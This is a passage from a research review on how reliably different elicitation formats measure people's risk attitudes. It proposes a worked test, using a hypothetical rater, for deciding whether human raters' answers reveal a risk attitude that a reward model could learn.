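On the list that changes the sure amount, people kept roughly the same positions relative to one another, but answers overall shifted between the first and second attempts. Csermely and Rabas recommend the list that changes the higher prize because it did well on all their measures of stability. Their ranking is uncertain, though, because only about a third of the participants, roughly 32 people, repeated any given list. With so few people, even the difference between 0.51 and 0.23 could easily be chance.

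Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, compared lists of paired gambles with ordered sets of gambles. Their 97 economics students made a choice, practised by rolling dice for 24 unpaid rounds and recording what they would have won, and then chose again.

| Format | Correlation before and after practice | Share who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered set of six gambles | 0.34 | 51% |
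| Ordered set of five gambles | 0.37 | 49% |
| List of 10 pairs | 0.69 | 36% |
| List of 20 pairs | 0.73 | 67% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with Caferra and colleagues' conclusion that behaviour changed more with the lists, particularly the complex ones. On the shorter list, fewer people changed their answer than in either ordered set. More people changed their answer on the 20-row list than in any other format, but on a list that long, someone can move by a row or two and still keep the same rank relative to others. Moving from one of six gambles to the next is a much bigger step.

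Students who made more recording mistakes while practising with the lists ended up making more safe choices, which suggests confusion can be mistaken for caution. No group repeated the task without practising, so the study can't show how much the practice itself mattered.

The correlations for the lists are also far higher than the 0.23 that Csermely and Rabas found for a similar list. Caferra and colleagues left out 25 attempts that students hadn't completed correctly, which probably raised their correlations. They also asked for a choice in every row, while Csermely and Rabas asked only for the row where the person would switch.

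In Shubatt and Yang's data, the best comparison for single choices, people changed between 16% and almost 30% of their answers when they saw the same pair again. Raters of chatbot answers also often give different scores to the same item.

### Asking again months later

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking during a day-long session. Some were self-reports about attitudes. Others, called frequency measures, asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The rest were behavioural tasks, mostly with real money, in which people chose between gambles or played games of chance. Six months later, 109 participants completed all the measures again.

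The largest body of evidence comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (2025), in which Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 respondents from 33 long-running surveys. They estimated each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error.

| Kind of measure | Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
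|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Frequency | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Both studies found that what people say about themselves is more stable than how they behave in the tasks. Individual frequency measures vary widely around their average, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour. A high figure doesn't necessarily mean a stable taste for risk, since people may keep smoking because they are addicted.

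The estimate for behavioural tasks rests on much less data, because these tasks supplied only about 2% of the meta-analysis's retest correlations, and nearly all of them were about money. Still, the estimates were low across task types, from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment.

Frey and colleagues doubt that self-reports are stable only because people have a fixed story about themselves. They cite research on impulsivity in which self-reports had a correlation of about 0.5 with what others said about the person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. They suggest that people answer general questions by recalling typical episodes from their lives, and that these memories change little from one occasion to the next.

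Averaging several behavioural tasks gives a more reliable score only if the tasks measure the same thing. If they do, and their errors are independent, the average of seven tasks that each have a reliability of 0.25 should have a reliability of 0.70. Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, but it was not much more stable over six months than the separate tasks.

### Do the formats agree with each other?

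Pedroni and colleagues (2017), working in the same research programme as Frey and colleagues, compared six methods of measuring risk-taking. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020), which takes its title from their paper, reports that they found people's risk-taking varied substantially between methods, even after allowing for measurement error and skill with numbers. They also found that people did not consistently follow either expected utility or prospect theory from one task to the next, according to the same account.

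Holzmeister and Stefan gave 198 students four tasks: a list of sure amounts, a list of paired gambles, an ordered set of gambles, and a "bomb" task. In the bomb task, a computer opens boxes one at a time, each adding 50 cents to the student's earnings, and the student decides when to stop. One of the 100 boxes hides a bomb that wipes out those earnings.

The researchers converted each answer into a range for the coefficient of risk aversion, and counted two tasks as agreeing if their ranges overlapped. On average, a student's answers agreed in 2.8 of the six possible pairs of the four tasks, compared with 1.3 for simulated people who answered at random. Another simulation drew each answer independently from those that real participants had given in that task, and its results were similar to the real ones. People who took more risk in one task tended to take more in another, but the correlations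 were only 0.22 to 0.37.

#### Do people know that their answers vary?

After each task, the students in Holzmeister and Stefan's study rated how risky their choice had been. On average, they rated their choices as riskier in the tasks where they had taken more risk. Students who were better with numbers, or who understood the tasks better, were no more consistent than the others. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that people deliberately take different amounts of risk in different tasks, so it is misleading to call them inconsistent.

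The ratings are weaker evidence of intent than this suggests, because people can see that a choice was risky without having wanted more risk in that task than in the previous one. But the finding counts against the idea that people fail to notice the difference. In another experiment that Holzmeister and Stefan cite, only about 13% of participants wanted to change their decisions when they had the chance. Such awareness makes the problem harder for a developer, because a rater who stands by both answers gives no reason to discard either.

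#### A general taste for risk, mostly outside the gambles

Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, similar to the general factor in intelligence research. Their model explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about a fifth of the total. The factor was also very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores six months apart.

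However, the general factor appeared in the self-reports and the frequency measures and explained little or nothing in the behavioural tasks. The behavioural tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08 with each other and 0.06 with the self-reports. So some people do seem to be consistently bolder than others, but standard gambles are a poor way to measure this difference.

Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures of the same kind agreed somewhat better than measures of different kinds. Average correlations within each kind were 0.41 for self-reports, 0.21 for frequency measures and 0.20 for behavioural tasks, while correlations between kinds were around 0.1 or lower.

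Noise partly explains why these measures correlate weakly. It limits how strongly two measures of the same thing can correlate, and the usual ceiling is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With Bagaïni and colleagues' average reliabilities, the ceiling for two behavioural tasks is 0.25, not far above the actual correlation of 0.20. For a behavioural task and a self-report, the ceiling is 0.39 but the actual correlation is 0.1, a large gap that noise doesn't explain. This calculation is crude because it applies averages to very different measures, but Frey and colleagues also found that the gap remained after they corrected for noise.

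#### Choices, valuations and unequal noise

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that one stable preference can produce different results in two formats if one format is noisier than the other. A difference between formats therefore doesn't always mean that people's preferences differ.

Suppose everyone values a gamble at $5, and we offer them a sure $4.50 instead. Their choices are noisy, so they act as if the gamble were worth $5 plus a random error with a standard deviation of $2. When they price the gamble, the error is smaller, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. If both errors follow a normal distribution, 40% of people will choose the sure amount, but only 16% will price the gamble below $4.50. People seem more cautious when they choose than when they set a price, although their preferences are the same in both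 cases.

O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of results a stable preference could produce, then checked 323 earlier experiments against them. Most of the experiments had found more caution in choices than in valuations. Even under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of them clearly conflicted with stable preferences.

Choices and valuations often imply different risk preferences, even for the same person. O'Donoghue and colleagues used data that linked each person's choices to their valuations. In about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, they rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable across the two formats. Neither format consistently made people look more cautious. Choices tended to look more cautious than valuations when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, but less cautious when the gamble had three outcomes. The test assumes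 that preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, so some of the rejections could come from that assumption.

Like Blavatskyy's model, this one implies that a person who usually chooses one option over another should usually value it more highly too, provided noise is equally likely to push an answer up or down. Most of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants don't fit that pattern.

#### The same choice inside a list

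Answers can change even when the wording and the gambles stay the same. Freeman and Mayraz (2018), in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking*, found that people took more risks when a choice between a sure prize and a gamble appeared in a list than when it appeared on its own. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found the same among online workers. They suggest that the cause may be paying for one randomly drawn row, which can affect the choices of people who don't follow expected utility, as Karni and Safra had warned.

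The spacing of the sure amounts also affects people's answers. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, a list might offer $10, $30, $50, $70 and $90, with as many sums above the expected value as below it. If each sum is instead double the one before ($5, $10, $20, $40 and $80), four of the five are below it. *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation* (2019) compared the two spacings. When the sums doubled, people's risk attitudes depended on whether the chance of winning was low or high, as prospect theory predicts, but this pattern disappeared when the sums were evenly spaced. A developer who fitted prospect theory to answers from the doubling list could therefore attribute to the raters a pattern caused by the spacing.

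### Does any format predict what people do?

Csermely and Rabas followed their price lists with two investment games and an auction. In each investment game, participants split €10 between safe bonds and a stock that was equally likely to pay off or lose everything. The stock's payoff was 2.5 times the investment in one game and 1.5 times in the other. In the auction, participants bid against a computer for a prize of €20.

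The list that changed the higher prize and the list that changed the chance of winning predicted behaviour best overall. Simple questions about willingness to take risks also predicted investment in the more generous game. No format predicted auction bids once the researchers controlled for personality and background, although answers on the chance-of-winning list correlated somewhat with the bids.

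These games took place in the same laboratory session as the price lists and resembled them, so they are an easy test. There is less evidence from ordinary life. Bagaïni and colleagues note that some self-reports predict real behaviour, but that few studies have examined this. They call for tests against more objective records, such as hospital visits and investment portfolios.

### Reading the odds or watching what happens

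In nearly all the experiments so far, people read the probabilities. A rater who watches clips of a robot has to learn them from examples, and people respond differently to risks they learn about this way. Hertwig and Wulff (2021) explain how psychologists study the difference in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*.

In a typical experiment, participants see two buttons, each linked to a hidden gamble. Each press shows one outcome, and people can press as often as they like before choosing one gamble to play. Other participants read a full description of the same gambles.

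For example, people might choose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which have almost the same average loss. Most people who read a description of the options take the sure loss, as if the 10% chance were larger than it is. Most people who learn the odds by pressing buttons take the gamble, as if the chance were smaller. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

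The size of the description-experience gap depends on the options. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, found that the two groups' choices differed by 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and by 7 points when both were risky. For outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, the average difference was 13.3 points.

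Small samples explain some of this. Someone who presses the button for the risky gamble ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing the loss, and may be judging sensibly from what they saw. But *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* found a gap even when two outcomes were equally likely. Almost everyone would see both outcomes in that case, so unseen rare events can't be the whole explanation.

The same could happen with the robot whose shortcut hits somebody 2% of the time. A rater who watches ten clips has an 82% chance of seeing no accident and will probably approve the shortcut, but might reject it after reading the odds. A reward model trained on judgements of the clips would then reward risk-taking more than one trained on judgements of the odds, even though the rater and the robot are the same.

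This is an inference from experiments with money, not a result about raters. Participants in those experiments drew the outcomes themselves and could win or lose, while a rater watches something happen to other people. Hertwig and Wulff say it is an open question how far such second-hand experience works like first-hand experience.

Showing more clips would reduce sampling error but might not close the gap. Developers could also state the odds next to the clips, perhaps in a fact box, a small table of how often a treatment helps and harms compared with a placebo. But people who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight, so a written description isn't a neutral standard either.

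### Which format suits raters?

The table compares the formats on the four meanings of stability. The numbers are correlations unless stated otherwise, and a dash means the studies discussed here offer no clear evidence.

| Format | Minutes later | Months later | Agreement with other formats | Prediction of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 16% to 30% of answers change | 0.46 on average for behavioural tasks | More cautious than the same choice in a list | — |
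| Certainty equivalent (list) | 0.51, with a general shift | — | 0.22 to 0.34 | Weak in laboratory games |
| Probability equivalent (list) | 0.51 | — | Most people look risk-seeking, unlike in most other lists | Among the best in laboratory games |
| Paired gambles, changing chances | 0.23, or about 0.7 with practice in between | 0.46 on average for behavioural tasks | 0.24 to 0.37 | Weak in laboratory games |
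| Paired gambles, changing higher prize | 0.45 | — | Most people look risk-averse | Among the best in laboratory games |
| Ordered set | 0.34 to 0.37 with practice in between | — | 0.34 to 0.35 | — |
| Investment task | — | — | — | Served as the behaviour to predict |
| Self-report | — | 0.68 | 0.41 with other self-reports, about 0.1 or less with behavioural tasks | Some evidence, but few studies |
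| Frequency | — | 0.65 | 0.21 with other frequency measures, about 0.1 or less with behavioural tasks | Already reports behaviour |

Self-reports give the most stable answers over months, but they don't provide a utility scale. Two people who both rate their willingness to take risks at 4 out of 10 might want very different chances of a cure before accepting a dangerous treatment, and a system that recommends treatments needs those chances. Self-reports could still help a developer check whether a group of raters is unusually bold or cautious.

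To get a utility scale, the developer has to ask about gambles. Probability equivalents are practical for this because they don't need outcomes that come in amounts. A rater can say what chance of a cure would be as good as staying ill, but nobody can write a price list of rising amounts of health or correctness. Participants in Csermely and Rabas's small sample also gave fairly consistent answers when asked again in this format. Its weakness is that it made most of them look risk-seeking, and Shubatt and Yang also found that people show different risk attitudes when they answer in probabilities instead of money.

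A stable answer may still not be valid. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants priced long shots consistently, but their prices did not match their choices. A developer who selected a format only for its repeatability could end up measuring very precisely how people tend to price bets, even if those prices don't reflect what they would choose.

The ranking of formats may also change when people judge AI outputs instead of money gambles. Raters often read advice that gives no odds and involves risks to other people, and none of the retest figures in the table come from such judgements. Bagaïni and colleagues found that two measures agree better when they cover the same area of life, and that the behavioural tasks in their data covered only 4 of 14 areas, mostly to do with money. If raters will judge medical advice, asking them about medical risks is therefore safer, even though money gambles are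 easier to write.

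## How can one test whether a rater's answers reveal a risk attitude?

Someone who would pay $5 for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, may like taking risks, or may have found the gamble hard to value and named a sum that felt about right. In the second case, they might make the same mistake about something equally hard to value that involves no risk. A reward model trained on their answers would then learn an apparent risk attitude that mostly reflects the difficulty of valuing the gamble.

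### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this idea with imaginary boxes. For a 90% chance of $25, participants saw 100 boxes, 90 with $25 inside and 10 with nothing, and could win the contents of one box drawn at random. For the riskless copy, they saw the same boxes but would get the average of all 100, a certain $22.50. Valuing the copy at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, however someone feels about risk.

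In the main version, 184 people valued gambles and copies on price lists. They overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and did the opposite with losses, as prospect theory describes. They made much the same errors with the copies, where Oprea estimates the pattern was 97% as strong. People who showed stronger distortions with gambles also tended to show stronger ones with copies (a correlation of 0.62).

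Another 100 people stated their values under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme instead of using price lists. Changing the method moved valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

### Did people notice that the risk was gone?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu re-analysed the data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarized their critique on the blog Data Colada. Participants had answered four comprehension questions about gambles and four about copies, and 75% got at least one wrong. The median participant among the other 25% valued the copies at exactly what they were worth, but valued the gambles roughly as prospect theory predicts.

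About 21% of participants also gave answers that no attitude to risk can justify, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25. In earlier experiments, about 3% did. Banki and colleagues put the rate among participants who had made comprehension errors at 5 to 10 times that of earlier studies. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, the rate was 12.4%.

Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, much as the pull towards the middle does in Shubatt and Yang's account. A random answer will usually be too high for 10% of $25 and too low for 90% of it. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, because someone who answers carelessly about gambles probably does the same with copies.

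Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds that the questions were meant to train people, not to measure confusion. Participants had to correct each mistake before moving on, and error rates on the questions about copies fell by more than half as they progressed. He also shows that the error-free group's average valuations of the copies still deviated in the direction of prospect theory, and so did about three-quarters of the group's individual valuation errors.

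The two sides disagree partly about whether to use the mean or the median. Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2*, defends the median because only about 3% of people valued the copy of the 10% gamble near the mean. The mean and the median can both be accurate descriptions, because many people who understood the copies valued them correctly, and those who didn't mostly erred in the same direction.

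Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says the copies were designed to detect careless answers. If rough answers distort the value people put on a copy, they probably distort the value people put on a gamble too. This is a good point about his own participants, but it applies to earlier studies only if people were about as careless in those, and the gap between 21% and 3% suggests that they weren't.

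#### A larger experiment

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30. The sure sum was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in about half of the questions and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who chose by average payoff would take the sure sum about half the time. In the riskless version, a fixed payment that people had to calculate replaced the gamble.

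| Version | Took the sure sum over the gamble | Took the plainly stated sum over the riskless copy |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, describing each option's payoffs before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| Reminder that the copies involve no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Copies modelled on Oprea's | 78% | 60% |
| Copies modelled on Oprea's, with a reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Copies modelled on Oprea's, only people without comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

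People stayed cautious about gambles in every version, but their apparent caution about the copies mostly disappeared once they saw the copies had no risk. When someone's description showed that they had mistaken a copy for a gamble, they took the plain sum 71% of the time, compared with 53% otherwise.

These experiments also weaken Oprea's reply. Errors on the comprehension questions predicted later confusion even though people had received corrections. The error-free group also looked slightly more cautious about gambles, although Oprea found the opposite in his own data. If errors merely identified people who take shortcuts everywhere, that group should have looked less cautious.

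However, Bernheim and colleagues studied choices between two options, so their results don't rule out a pull towards the middle in valuations on a price list.

#### Mistakes or tastes?

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless copies can produce the same distortions but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory from general principles of perception, such as that people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to, and they thought some of the resulting choices were irrational. Finding the same pattern without risk therefore supports their account.

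Wakker blames much of the confusion on the word "preference". Economists usually use it to mean whatever people choose, while Oprea uses it to mean what would be best by a person's own standards. Oprea agrees that the patterns are real, and asks whether they come from a taste for risk or from the shortcuts people use when a gamble is hard to value.

Developers also need to know whether a rater's answers reveal a risk attitude or a shortcut, because a system that predicts what raters will say should learn their shortcuts, but one that acts on their behalf probably shouldn't.

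The 97% figure probably reflects confusion in Oprea's experiment more than how people value gambles in general. But both sides agree that rough answers can look like a risk attitude. Riskless copies of the gambles are a good way to check for this if raters first show that they understand them, and the copies can be part of a longer test.

### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a rater, Dana, has a risk attitude that a reward model could learn. Dana sees 100 pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot. She chooses one bet from each pair and, in separate sessions, names the lowest price at which she would sell each of the 200 bets. Later, after answering other questions, she repeats both tasks. This is the temporal check that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, applied to two formats.

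Dana makes the same choice both times in 85 of the 100 pairs. Suppose that she has a settled preference in each pair and that each answer has the same chance e of going against it by accident. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Setting this to 0.85 gives an error rate e of about 8.2%. Even a perfect model of Dana's preferences could predict only about 92% of her answers, so a developer who sees 90% accuracy shouldn't expect much improvement. With only 100 pairs, the true agreement could easily be between 78% and 92%, which corresponds to error rates between about 13% and 4%.

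The formula assumes that Dana doesn't change her mind. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models of risky decision* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) makes that assumption only within a block of questions and lets true preferences change between blocks. Repeats within a session are therefore best for estimating error, because repeats weeks apart also pick up changes of mind. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018) list error, changes of mind and real differences between people as sources of variation.

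Asking raters the same question more than twice helps. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge every problem four times and fitted two error rates to each problem instead of assuming one rate for all problems. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, develops ways to estimate one person's true preferences from few repeats.

Some people also vary their answers on purpose. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that around 40% of participants still mixed their answers to questions where one option was plainly better, even in a version of the experiment that reduced such mixing. The 8.2% therefore summarizes how much Dana's answers vary, which isn't necessarily how often she makes a mistake.

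If Dana's answers had agreed only about half the time, the developer could stop here, because the developer could learn nothing from them. The developer should also switch the bets' positions, in case the answers agree only because Dana always picks the bet on the left.

### Questions with a right answer

A 94% chance of $4.75 is better than a 90% chance of $4.75, whatever one's attitude to risk. Economists say the first bet dominates the second. A rater who often picks the worse bet is misreading the questions or not paying attention.

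The developer needs such questions in both formats, because someone who prices bets carelessly can go undetected if the developer only repeats questions. The confused person described earlier, who names random prices up to each bet's prize, prices the long shot higher about 89% of the time. If they price both bets twice, the order will match about 80% of the time, almost as often as Dana's. But when two bets have the same prize and different odds, this person will price the worse one higher half the time.

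Dana chooses the worse bet in one of 20 choices and prices the worse bet higher in one of 20 pairs, so she seems to understand both tasks. The appropriate comparison for her error rate depends on the task format. *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) compares violation rates across a broad set of tasks used to measure risk preferences.

These questions are easier than the ones the developer cares about, so passing them shows that Dana is reading the odds but not that she can weigh a large prize against a small chance of winning it.

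### Taking out the risk

Next, Dana sees riskless copies of 40 of the pairs. The two averages in each pair differ by $1, and the safe bet has the higher average in half of the pairs. Before she answers, she states the least and the most that each copy could pay her. If she understands that a copy has no risk, she will give the same amount for both.

Dana chose the safe bet in 36 of these 40 pairs when she saw the original gambles. With the copies, she chose the copy of the safe bet only 21 times and the larger payment 37 times. Her caution when choosing therefore depends on the risk and doesn't come from trouble with the arithmetic.

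When pricing gambles, however, she asks $7 for the long shot in the running example. With the earlier utility curve x^α, this implies an α of about 1.4, which is strongly risk-seeking. But she also asks $6.50 for its riskless copy, which is worth $4.46. She therefore adds $2.04 even without risk, so most of the extra $2.54 in her price for the gamble probably comes from the way she sets prices.

A rater can still be cautious about a copy for several reasons. Bernheim and colleagues found signs that some people avoid options they have to calculate because they don't trust their own arithmetic. Stating the result beside each copy would remove that worry, but, as Oprea notes, it would also remove the difficulty the copy is supposed to preserve.

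Copies also require outcomes that come in amounts. A developer can offer 10% of $25 or 10% of an hour saved, but not 10% of a cure. For medical advice, the developer would have to test raters on money or time and hope that any shortcuts they use there also appear when they judge medical outcomes.

### The same gambles in two formats

Even if Dana's choices and prices reflect the same preferences, errors will sometimes make them disagree. If both formats have an error rate of 8.2% and the errors are independent, the formats should disagree in 2 × 0.082 × 0.918 of the pairs, or about 15%, just as repeated choices do. The disagreements should split evenly, with about 7.5% in each direction, whichever bets she prefers.

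Dana's first answers to the 100 pairs look like this:

| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 30 | 45 |
| Chose the long shot | 4 | 21 |

The rater chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 45 pairs. Errors alone should produce seven or eight such pairs, and even an error rate of 13% would produce only about 11. After correcting for errors, the preferences shown by her choices and her prices seem to conflict in about 49 pairs, all in the same direction, and the likely cause is the way she was asked.

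This conclusion depends on the two formats having similar error rates, so Dana also prices every bet twice. Suppose a rater always prefers the safe bet and chooses with 8.2% error, but prices the bets in the wrong order 30% of the time. About 28% of the rater's answers will be reversals in the usual direction and 6% in the opposite one, although the procedure favours neither bet. Dana's price orders match across repeats in 85% of pairs, the same as her choices, so unequal noise doesn't explain her answers.

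The choice of second format also matters. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people named probability equivalents instead of certainty equivalents, and Blavatskyy's model of noise could account for the rest. If a rater's choices conflict with their prices, probability equivalents are worth trying before concluding that the choices don't agree with any other kind of answer.

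### Predicting answers the model hasn't seen

A model can fit a rater's past answers without learning anything general. The developer should therefore fit it to some of the gambles and check how well it predicts the answers to the rest. Repeats of a gamble must stay in the same group, or the model could memorize the answer.

The developer fits one model to Dana's choices and another to her prices, then tests each on new gambles in both formats.

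| Prediction based on | New choices predicted | New price orders predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's choices | 88% | 51% |
| Dana's prices | 51% | 87% |
| Always guessing her most common answer in that format | 75% | 66% |

The models come close to the 92% ceiling and clearly beat a constant guess when tested within their own format, but they do worse than a constant guess across formats. Someone who tested the choice model only on choices would think the developer had found Dana's attitude to risk.

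Real people can show this pattern too, as Loomes and Pogrebna's participants did.

### Checking the questions with simulated raters

If the model had failed to predict Dana's choices, the questions might have been at fault. To check, the developer can simulate raters with known risk attitudes, have them answer the same questions with realistic errors, and see whether the model recovers those attitudes. The developer should do this before any real rater answers, then repeat it with the error rates measured in real raters.

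The classic reversal pairs would fail this check. When both bets have the same expected value, every risk-averse rater prefers the safe bet, so the choices can't show whether someone is slightly or extremely risk-averse. The developer can fix this by raising the long shot's prize until raters switch. For a safe bet paying $4.75 at 94% and a long shot with a 21% chance, the switching points are:

| Simulated rater's α | Takes the long shot once its prize exceeds |
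|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | About $21 |
| 0.85 | About $28 |
| 0.7 | About $40 |
| 0.5 | About $95 |

A question set with prizes between $20 and $30 could distinguish the first two raters from each other but not the last two. Errors make the estimates even less precise, especially if people make more of them near their switching points, so the simulations should include that possibility.

The developer should also simulate raters who distort probabilities, or who have no risk attitude and follow a shortcut such as choosing the bigger prize. If the model assigns one of these raters a precise α, then a precise α for Dana is weak evidence about Dana's risk attitude. A successful simulation shows only that the questions can reveal the kind of attitude the developer programmed, not that people have it.

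### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recoverable | Answers are steady and respect dominance. Departures from the average payoff mostly vanish in riskless copies. Formats disagree no more than errors predict, and a model fitted to one predicts the other. |
| Recoverable within one format only | One format passes the checks, but its results don't carry over to the other. |
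| Too noisy to tell | Repeats often disagree, or the model can't recover simulated attitudes at the rater's error rate. |
| No sign of an attitude | Answers are steady, but the same departures appear in riskless copies, or a simple habit predicts the answers just as well. |

Dana gets the second verdict because her choices reveal a risk attitude, but her prices mostly reflect how she sets prices. A rater whose answers always followed the average payoff would get the first verdict, since risk neutrality is also a risk attitude.

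A noisy rater might give the same answer to only 60% of repeated questions. This implies an error rate of about 28%, so even a perfect model could predict only about 72% of the answers. Such a rater may have a definite attitude to risk that the test would fail to detect.

There are no established cut-offs for these verdicts. A developer could use simulated raters to set them before looking at the real answers, to avoid picking whichever cut-off gives the preferred result. The full test also takes a lot of rater time. Dana made 200 choices and named 400 prices, even without the additional checks, so a developer would probably give the full test to a sample of raters and shorter versions to the rest.

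### What to do when the test fails

Asking each question several times can reduce the errors of a noisy rater. Taking the majority of three answers would cut Dana's error rate from 8.2% to about 1.9%, if the errors are independent. An error rate of 28% would only fall to about 19%, so the worst cases would need many more repeats or easier questions.

#### Match the format to the use

Loomes and Pogrebna advise researchers to measure risk attitudes with a procedure as similar as possible to the decision they are studying, and ideally to check the result with a second procedure. A developer could use raters' choices to train a chatbot that recommends one of two plans, and the prices raters give to train an agent that bids for insurance. The developer then doesn't have to decide which format shows what people really want, and the approach suits raters like Dana.

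However, a matching format can pass its bias on to the system's behaviour. An agent trained on Dana's prices might pay nearly $7 for a long shot worth $4.46 on average, although she would rather have the safe bet. Loomes and Pogrebna also warn that people who are unsure of their preferences may answer consistently because a task suggests an easy rule of thumb, which may be of no use in other tasks. If a rater shows no sign of a risk attitude in any format, matching the format has no known attitude to preserve.

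#### Keep several attitudes in play

A developer can instead keep every risk attitude consistent with the evidence and let the system act alone only when all of them lead to the same choice. Suppose a noisy rater's α could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. In the example above, the system would take the safe bet if the long shot's prize were below about $21 and the long shot if it were above about $95. For prizes in between, it would ask or present both options. For Dana, it could keep one model of her choices and another of her prices.

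This approach limits conclusions to what the answers support, and it reveals which decisions depend on the uncertainty. But the range from $21 to $95 is wide, and a robot in a crowd can't stop to ask. A system that has to act needs a rule for settling disagreements between models, and any such rule builds in an attitude to risk. For example, if the system always follows the most cautious model, it will be cautious even when most raters are not.

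#### Learn the values and set the risk rule openly

Raters could judge only how good or bad each outcome is, while the developer publishes a rule for combining those values with the odds. The rule might maximize the average value or give extra weight to severe harm. Users and regulators could then read and debate the rule, which is much harder when a reward model has learned it from thousands of answers. This option is most attractive when raters show no sign of a risk attitude, because the rule then overrides no attitude that the test could detect.

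Oprea's position supports this approach. He argues that if the distortions are mistakes, they tell us little about people's tastes and shouldn't guide policy. Wakker cites a less drastic method that he published with Bleichrodt and Pinto in 2001. It uses prospect theory to remove the distortions from people's answers and estimate their underlying values. A developer could try this on raters' answers about gambles, but it depends on having the right model of the distortions.

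The main objection is that some of the caution may be genuine. Bernheim and colleagues found that people who understood the task remained cautious about gambles but not about riskless copies of them. A rule that ignores this caution may therefore override something people care about. For example, a patient can reasonably refuse an operation that has good results on average.

The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because the developer needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and comparisons of outcomes often don't reveal this. Asking about gambles would reveal it, but would bring back the problem the developer was trying to avoid. Asking for ratings or prices of guaranteed outcomes would avoid the gambles, but those answers can also depend on the format, so the developer would have to test them in more than one format.
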